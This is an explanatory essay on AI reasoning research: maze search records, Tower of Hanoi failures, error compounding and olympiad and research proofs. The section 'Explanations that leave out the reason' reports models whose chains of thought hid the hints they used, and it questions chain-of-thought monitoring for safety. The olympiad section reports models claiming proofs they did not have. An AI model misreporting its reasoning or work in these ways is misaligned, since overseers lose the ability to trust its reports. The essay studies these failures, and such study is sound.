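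The two tests with unknown operations are also unfair. The labels F1 and F2 have no meaning outside these puzzles, so a model that has never seen F2 in use can't know what it does, and neither could a person. A better test of reasoning would explain both operations in the prompt. Shift-cipher tests come close to this, and o3-mini was nearly perfect on them when the words were common. Nobody seems to have published a test of the letter puzzles on a leading model of 2026.

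Zhao and colleagues also support their view with a theorem:

error on test questions ≤ error in training + 2BΔ + sampling error

Here B is the largest possible loss on one question, and Δ measures how different the test questions are from the training data, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem limits how badly a model can do when the questions are similar, but it doesn't show that a model must do badly when they differ. If every wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the right-hand side reaches 1 once Δ is 0.5, so the theorem then allows any error rate.

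The researchers acknowledge that their puzzles lack the variety of natural language, and that only the companies that build commercial models can measure how much a question differs from the training data. This second problem makes their general claim hard to test, because they could attribute any success to similar training data.

The experiment gives strong evidence that narrow training produces narrow chains of thought, even when the model knows every operation it needs. It doesn't show that next-token prediction in particular is the cause, because the data allowed a shortcut that any training objective could have rewarded.

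### Search records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The intermediate text in the training data had nothing to do with the question, whereas in the letter puzzles it was meant to help with the answer.

The intermediate text came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell it discovers a score:

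f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal. The algorithm repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest score and adds its neighbours to the list of cells to explore, until it reaches the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues had the algorithm print a record of every cell it added or finished exploring. A program could then replay a model's record and find any illegal step, which it could not do with ordinary prose.

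They trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from each maze with its own search record and path. For others, the researchers shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of a different maze but still with its own correct path. The table shows how often the models found a valid path:

| Text before the path in training | Trained and tested on mazes without loops | Trained on mazes without loops, tested on caves | Trained and tested on randomly placed walls | Trained on randomly placed walls, tested on caves |
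|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Correct record | 79.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Record of another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record, but they often found more paths than the models trained on correct ones. They did so again when the researchers repeated the random-wall experiment with different random starting parameters.

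Models trained on correct records did not always write correct ones either. Of the valid paths found by the model trained on random walls, 81.1% came after a valid record. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid records fell to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the path, so this training did not penalize invalid records.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether models write more when a problem is harder. For mazes like those in training, the rank correlation between the length of a model's record and the length of the true search was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. For an unfamiliar type of maze, it was 0.02. The model also failed on 95 of 100 trivial problems with no walls, often writing until it ran out of space. A long chain of thought may therefore mean that a problem is unfamiliar rather than difficult.

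The experiment didn't establish why irrelevant records help. They may give the network more computation before it writes the path. Training on them may also teach it how neighbouring cells connect, which would help with any maze.

A further test on a larger model counts against the idea that the content never matters. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text, on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the records in plain English:

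| Text before the path in training | Mazes of the same type | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct record | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Record of another maze | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues say these results are largely consistent with the earlier ones. But here the wrong records were no better than no records. Correct records were clearly best for long corridors, but the model trained on paths alone did better in the caves. The researchers also suspect that Qwen3 had seen similar mazes before, so this test doesn't settle the question.

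### Dots, missing steps and wrong numbers

Other studies changed or removed the steps. Quanta Magazine describes work from New York University (2024) in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. It also reports on a study of leading open reasoning models on mathematics questions by researchers from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley (2025). Between 30% and 60% of the models' steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and accuracy barely fell when the researchers removed half of them.

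In contrast, a single wrong number can do great damage. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school word problem and asked them to finish it. In one test, they changed the result of a calculation in that beginning. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models on 100 problems:

| | Correct beginning | Beginning with a wrong number |
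|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons and gets three times as many from a friend, then gives away half of the total. The altered solution had 42 + 14 = 54 rather than 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. On another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong number a typo, recalculated it and got the right answer. Mistral Large also corrected that error, but without pointing it out.

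Other changes had much smaller effects. Removing steps lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it by less than 1 point. All the problems were short and fairly easy, so the large models' ability to recover may not extend to long or difficult solutions.

### How these findings fit together

These results are compatible because the models had learned to use intermediate text differently. For the maze models trained on shuffled records, the records never helped to predict the path, so training did not reward relying on them. Models such as Gemma and Ministral learned from ordinary text, in which a calculated number is usually right and the next line usually depends on it, so next-token training rewarded them for carrying 54 forward.

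Tests that mixed correct and wrong records support this explanation. With a smaller set of 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped some of the records but recovered when they swapped all or nearly all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can learn to use a record that is always right or ignore one that is always wrong, but it's hard to do either when the record is right half the time.

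The tasks also differ in how much they need written steps. Qwen3-8B found 99.7% of paths in familiar mazes without writing any steps first, though it could work out part of each path while writing it. A large model can calculate 42 + 14 in a single forward pass, so it loses little if the written calculation is missing or wrong. But on shift ciphers, GPT-4 lost nearly all the benefit of a chain of thought when it had to write asterisks instead of letters.

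Dots and asterisks, like the filler numbers that helped Gemini 3 Pro combine facts, can only give a model more room for work it can do in parallel. If the usual assumption about circuits is right, dots could not replace the written orders in the five-cup problem.

A step with little effect on the answer can still be useful as a check. If someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second sum doesn't change the answer, but it could have caught a mistake in the first. Long chains of thought contain many such checks and repetitions. The 30–60% figure also means that at least 40% of each model's steps had more than a minimal effect.

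### Explanations that leave out the reason

Even when a chain of thought helps, it may not show what determined the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and found that reasoning models sometimes used a hint to reach an answer, while their chains of thought argued for that answer without mentioning the hint.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was similarly inaccurate. It described the school method, but the model used a different one internally. Reinforcement learning may not correct this. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts it gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

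This matters for safety because some researchers hope to detect dangerous behaviour by reading what models write before they act. Valmeekam and colleagues warn against relying on this without better evidence that the text corresponds to the model's internal computation. The theorems suggest that their warning applies less strongly when a task takes more sequential steps than the network has layers, because some intermediate results must then pass through the text, though they might not be in a form that people can read. A model can use a hint, by contrast, in a single forward pass without writing anything about it.

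### Mitchell, Kambhampati and Bubeck

In July 2026, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought improve accuracy, that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed. These points fit nearly all the experiments but don't explain the results. She also argued that a right answer reached for the wrong reason is harder to trust, especially in fields where answers are hard to check.

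Kambhampati, a co-author of *Beyond Semantics*, compares written steps to words that a person mumbles to jog their memory. In his view, the steps fill the model's context with text that makes the right answer easier to retrieve approximately from its training, and it hardly matters whether they form a sensible argument. This explanation accounts well for the dots and the shuffled search records. It also fits the progress in mathematics and programming, where training can reward answers that a computer has checked.

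Kambhampati's view is harder to reconcile with the results in which content mattered. If the words were only a memory aid, changing 56 to 54 should not so reliably spoil a small model's answer, and correct records should not have helped Qwen3-8B so much more than wrong ones in mazes with long corridors. He does allow that related words may help more than unrelated ones. Valmeekam and colleagues accept that intermediate text can have a meaning people would recognise, but argue that it doesn't need one.

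Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI treats the chain of thought as the model's actual reasoning. His main evidence is the solution to the unit distance problem, which he said the model found through its own reasoning, without a program such as Lean to check its steps. This view best explains how a model can produce a long new proof, which can't be in the training data and has many steps that depend on earlier ones. The view doesn't explain why models use hints without mentioning them, or why so many steps can be removed without changing the answer.

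OpenAI published a summary of the chain of thought behind the solution, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Bubeck, however, said that the company had released the chain of thought itself. The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that failures found in small open models may not extend to the newest commercial ones. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outside researchers can't check which steps those models depend on.

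## The Tower of Hanoi: long executions and accumulated error

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take seven moves. With the disks numbered from smallest to largest, the player moves disk 1 to the third peg, disk 2 to the second peg, 1 onto 2, 3 to the third peg, 1 to the first peg, 2 onto 3, and 1 onto 2.

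To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Ten disks therefore take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575, but none of the moves is difficult. With an even number of disks, the player can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right (or from the third peg back to the first) and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. So the puzzle mainly tests how long someone can follow a simple procedure without a mistake.

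### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple that included some of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic used the puzzle to test reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, also used three others:

- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
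- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. A program replayed each list of moves and rejected it if any move was illegal.

On easy puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early and then tried wrong ones. They did clearly better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

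The models' reasoning also became shorter as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. Carrying out a method should take much less computation than finding one, so the researchers concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps.

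Giving the models the algorithm would also make no difference if they already knew it, which is likely for such a famous puzzle. The researchers replied in a revised version in November 2025 that supplying an algorithm had also not helped on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. This makes it more likely that the models' difficulty was in carrying out the moves.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

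*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply to Apple, began as a joke. In it, Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. He later explained that he had intended "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*), but The Decoder reported that many people took the paper for a serious rebuttal. The paper contains errors, but some of its points are right.

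The strongest objection is about River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Apple tested such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that most of the models already failed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen also claims that the models lost marks for correctly recognising that some puzzles were impossible, but gives no evidence that they did.

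The argument about output limits is much weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and fits within the 64,000 that Apple allowed, while a 13-disk solution doesn't. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600. An early version of Lawsen's comment overestimated the length by assuming that a model would rewrite the growing list of moves at every step. The corrected version concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

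This may explain some failures on large puzzles, and Apple has since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. It doesn't explain the failures on eight disks, where the first mistake was an illegal move, typically around move 40 of 255, rather than an early stop.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar argument about Python programs. According to The Decoder, he also thought a model showed good judgement by looking for an alternative to writing out thousands of error-prone moves.

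Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether the models could carry out the steps themselves. Both sides can be right, because a model may be able to write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but still make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. GPT-4o, for example, wrote correct programs for shift ciphers that it could not reliably decode.

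### A replication with shorter answers

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then gave it the resulting position and asked for the next few. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more, so the length of a single answer can't have been the main problem. A version in which two copies of the model took turns did worse, having trouble with as few as four disks. The copies usually made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

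The model also produced less reasoning per request on the puzzles that were too hard for it. A tendency to avoid long answers doesn't explain this well, since each request asked for only a few moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the model detects when a puzzle is beyond its ability, but they did not test this.

They conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the model must still get every move right when the answer is split. A model with a small chance of error on each move would still fail most long puzzles.

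In River Crossing, by contrast, when the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved some with 100 pairs and about 200 crossings. These puzzles were simple because the boat held four. One pair could stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so no actor was ever separated from their agent. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three.

The models Apple tested also failed solvable River Crossing puzzles, so the paper's abstract goes too far in attributing Apple's results to the unsolvable ones. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, where most of those models had collapsed. This suggests that the early collapse was a weakness of those particular models. Gemini's 200 correct crossings also show that the number of moves alone doesn't determine when a model fails.

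### How errors compound

A simple calculation can explain a sudden collapse without any change in how a model works. If each move is correct with probability p, then n moves are all correct with probability pⁿ. Each extra disk roughly doubles n and therefore roughly squares the chance of success:

| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves correct | 99.9% correct | 99.99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
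| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.001% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve most five-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk ones. Unlike the shortcut failure on star graphs, this kind of failure can happen even if the model learned the method in training.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same calculation to tokens in 2023 to argue against language models in general. He accepts in his posts that training can make errors rarer but says it can't eliminate the problem, and he calls for models that don't generate text one token at a time. In September 2025 he was still telling audiences that token-by-token models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

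The argument assumes that errors are independent and that a model never corrects them. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption, as *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes. The second assumption is false in general. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, recalculated a wrong number that researchers had planted in its solution. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out that the algebra is right but may describe a different system from the one people use.

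Apple's results only partly fit the formula. A model with a 2.5% chance of error on every move would make its first mistake after about 40 moves on average, which matches the eight-disk result, but it would also fail more than half of the five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those. It also made over 100 correct moves on ten disks but fewer than 50 on twelve, although with a constant error rate the first mistake would come at about the same point in both. The error rate must therefore have varied with the puzzle or with what the model had already written.

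Compounding explains the shorter puzzles even less well. To fail 95% of River Crossing puzzles that take 11 moves, a model would have to get about a quarter of its moves wrong. An error rate that high reflects a weak grasp of the puzzle rather than occasional slips. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few in training, but they didn't check any training data.

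They also tested whether random choices between tokens caused the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. It then failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with random choices allowed. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but errors could still compound because the most probable token can also be wrong.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

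Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that the same formula gives reason for optimism. It implies that a model can complete

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps before its chance of having made no mistake falls to one half. At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69. At 99.9% it is 693, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. An improvement of less than one percentage point can therefore make a model able to complete tasks ten times as long.

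One experiment measured execution separately from planning by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asking them to keep a running total. If "crane" is 14 and "lemon" is −30, the total is 14 after the first word and −16 after the second. The prompt supplied the method and the numbers. Nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first total right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns.

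The models also became less accurate as they went on. This could be because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained their earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the previous totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and larger size did not prevent this.

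Because only the history changed, this is strong evidence that mistakes lead to further mistakes. LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, so it understates the problem for these models. Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token training is the cause. A model that has learned to continue a text in the most likely way may continue a list full of wrong totals with another wrong total. This is plausible, but they did not vary the training to test it.

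Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to work toward the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. It may also help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped models without reasoning, so the deletion probably explains at least part of the difference.

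The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

| | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about 99.99% accuracy per step, enough to solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi 90% of the time. The comparison is loose, because a model can add a list of numbers in groups and in any order, while each move in the puzzle depends on the position left by the previous move.

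### A million moves without a mistake

A system can also prevent errors from accumulating by correcting each one before the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

Each request covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The system repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed that answer's position to the next request. It discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

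If p is the chance that a single response is right, and all the wrong responses agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Suppose p is 0.999. With k = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion at each step, and the chance of completing the puzzle without an error is 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of completing it would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer puzzles would need few extra votes per move.

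Voting works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one, so it can fail on steps where the model keeps making the same mistake. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong twice. During the full puzzle, one step still needed 18 rounds of votes.

How often the system votes also matters. When Sinha and colleagues had models vote on the final total of a long list, the models could handle only slightly longer lists. Long calculations can go wrong in many different places, and if most of them contain an error, there may be no correct majority.

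Meyerson and colleagues' result refutes the idea that a system built from language models must fail on long tasks. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could solve the puzzle alone, because people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and a program counted the votes. The Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide into steps that can be put to a vote, because the strategy leaves exactly one correct move at each step and a program can check whether two answers match. In a mathematical proof, by contrast, two versions of a step can be worded differently and both be right.

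The researchers also found that the error rate on single moves stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. If this is true of other models too, the position of the disks did not make large puzzles hard for the models Apple tested. A more likely cause is the long record of earlier moves, which Meyerson and colleagues' system never included in the model's input.

### Newer models

Models released after Apple's study still lose accuracy sharply as puzzles get larger. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models, including GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often dropped by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

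A sharp decline in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can't show whether a model is pattern matching or following the right algorithm with occasional mistakes. Utsho and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect a model that follows an algorithm to decline gradually. But their own formula for accuracy is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where p is the chance of getting each move right and n is the number of disks. It predicts a sharp decline even if the model applies the right algorithm and makes a mistake only once in a thousand moves.

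Recent results are better on block-stacking problems, which are related to another of Apple's puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved these problems and still did well when the researchers disguised them. Earlier, GPT-4's performance on Blocks World collapsed when Kambhampati's group renamed the objects and actions.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that Apple's conclusions were wrong. He said the failures came from a quirk in the training of older models and no longer occur in GPT-5.5 or later models. Kambhampati instead thinks Apple found the limit of how many steps the models' training enabled them to follow, and that newer models can follow more steps without necessarily having learned the algorithm. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory had published results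 similar to Apple's, said an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not people call it reasoning.

There seems to be no published Tower of Hanoi test of GPT-5.5 or any later model. Such a test would need to cover a wide range of puzzle sizes to settle the disagreement. A model that made independent errors on 0.01% of its moves and never corrected them would solve 90% of ten-disk puzzles but only 4% of fifteen-disk puzzles. If it were tested only on ten disks, it might seem to have overcome the problem.

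## Olympiad proofs: from failed arguments in 2025 to full marks in 2026

One invalid step can ruin a proof, just as one illegal move ruins a solution to the Tower of Hanoi. But someone writing a proof also has to find the steps, and usually no program checks them. In early 2025, reasoning models could match top human competitors in contests that require only a numerical answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models could also write proofs.

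The evaluation used the six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Testing began within hours of their release, so the first models tested could not have trained on them. Each model wrote four solutions to each problem, and two experts marked every solution out of 7, for a maximum of 42 points across the six problems.

Most of the models scored below 5%. On average, o3-mini earned 0.9 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 (25%), and an updated DeepSeek-R1 that the researchers added later averaged 12.6 (30%), but both earned nearly all their points on the two easiest problems.

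### Where the proofs went wrong

The graders recorded the first serious mistake in each failed solution and sorted the mistakes into four kinds:

- Faulty logic was the most common. Models made unjustified leaps or dismissed a crucial step as "trivial".
- Some solutions relied on a false or unproved assumption. For example, o3-mini took it for granted that a certain point lay outside a circle.
- Others used a hopeless strategy. Most models tried to prove that Bob wins a game in which Alice has a winning strategy.
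- A few contained a serious miscalculation. DeepSeek-R1 got 1,894,391 for a sum that is really 3,395,016, and so rejected a correct answer.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking made a typical leap on the second problem, which is about a polynomial with no repeated roots and a constant term other than zero. Every divisor of a certain degree k has at least one coefficient equal to zero, and the task is to prove that some root is not a real number. The model assumed that all the roots were real and looked for a contradiction, which is a sensible approach. It then chose the roots 1, 2, 3 and so on. If k is 2, one divisor is

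(x − 1)(x − 2) = x² − 3x + 2

This has no zero coefficient, so the polynomial doesn't meet the condition. The model concluded that no polynomial with only real roots could meet it. But it had chosen roots that were all positive, which makes a zero coefficient impossible. If the roots include 1 and −1, one divisor is

(x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1

and the coefficient of x is zero. A proof has to show that some other divisor will still have no zero coefficient. That is the hard part of the problem, and the model skipped it.

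Petrov and colleagues often saw models generalise from a few cases like this. The habit can work well when a contest asks only for a number, so training that rewards correct final answers may encourage it. QwQ-32B made a mistake that points more clearly to such training. Asked for all the integers with a certain property, it correctly found that they were the positive even numbers. It then wrongly claimed that the problem "requires a boxed answer" and boxed only the number 2. Developers often train models to box their final answers so that a program can find and mark them, so this mistake probably came from reinforcement learning rather than from next-token prediction.

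People who fail an Olympiad problem usually know they have failed, but the models almost always claimed to have a proof. The only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3.

### From a quarter of the marks to all of them

Scores rose quickly over the next 16 months. *MathArena* (2025), an evaluation by many of the same researchers, found that every public model still scored below 40% on the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Stronger, unreleased models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

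| Competition | Model | Score | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | Experts |
| IMO 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 83% (35 of 42) | IMO graders |
| USAMO 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | Three language models, then people |
| USAMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | Three language models, then people |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% | Three language models, then people |
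| IMO 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 100% (42 of 42) | Reported by Anthropic |

The 2025 medals were weaker evidence of progress than they seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 earned full marks in 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model worked without tools, so it could not run code or use a proof checker.

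MathArena has since retired its competition tests, partly because the best models had little left to gain on them (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). These models and the ones that failed in March 2025 all began with next-token training, which therefore can't by itself explain the earlier failures.

Language models now do much of the marking, which can make scores less reliable. When Petrov and colleagues tried models as graders in 2025, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while human experts gave them 0.9. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct USAMO solutions and compared 20 model graders with human experts. Two experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human marks, but they gave identical marks only 58% of the time.

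This is less of a concern for the 2026 USAMO scores, because people reviewed every solution. It matters more when a result is close. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, for example, the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points on the 2026 IMO, one more than it needed for gold. A slightly stricter grader could have put it below the gold threshold.

Some models have also become much better at admitting failure. Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. In the August 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses and never claimed to have a proof. It called the statement false in 77 responses and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91.

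Other models are less reliable. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% on this test and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. A model that always said it could not find a proof would score 66.7%, so Gemini 4 Argon must often have claimed to have proved a false statement or proved a different one without saying so.

### Proofs of open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a good student can find in a few hours. First Proof, an exam for AI set by research mathematicians, is harder. For its second round, in June 2026, the organisers collected problems from many fields and paid experts to grade the answers, as Scientific American reported. AI systems solved six or seven of the ten problems.

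A month earlier, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős conjectured that the number could not grow as fast as n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above 0. The model disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ could be 0.014, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

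With δ at 0.014, the number of pairs per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. Nobody could confirm this by drawing the points and counting the pairs, so the result depends entirely on the proof. OpenAI says the model used no proof checker, and independent mathematicians checked the argument afterwards. This is strong evidence that a model can write a long, valid and original argument without a program correcting its steps, though a single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

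The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of something different. The hypothesis, from 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. In Lean, the argument that Marta the vintner must pay her guild's levy would look like this, with a few definitions left out:

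```
theorem marta_pays
  (h1 : ∀ x, Vintner x → Guild x)
  (h2 : ∀ x, Guild x → Levy x)
  (h3 : Vintner Marta) : Levy Marta :=
  h2 Marta (h1 Marta h3)
```

The last line applies the first rule to Marta and then the second rule to the result. If the line left out the first rule, Lean would reject the proof, even though the conclusion is true. Lean therefore tests validity, which the next-token loss does not measure.

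A proof that Lean accepts could still be a proof of the wrong statement. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks that volunteers made within a day:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
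3. The theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent tools.
4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

The fourth check mattered because people had recently used AI to find bugs in Lean's own checker and in others. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner describes building a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. That checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

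The code has 17 million lines in 175,187 files (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). At that length, even a tiny rate of uncorrected errors would almost certainly ruin the proof. Lean can find an invalid step before other steps depend on it, much as voting did in the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi.

However, the argument may be much shorter than the number of lines suggests. According to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge has admitted that the code is full of rubbish and that the 250,000-page written version he had mentioned was a joke.

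Claude also had expert help. An unreleased version tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, though it improved a known bound on a related question (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). The successful proof came after Alpöge had guided the search for months. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The result shows that a mathematician, a language model and a proof checker can together produce an enormous valid proof, but it is weaker evidence about what the model could do alone.

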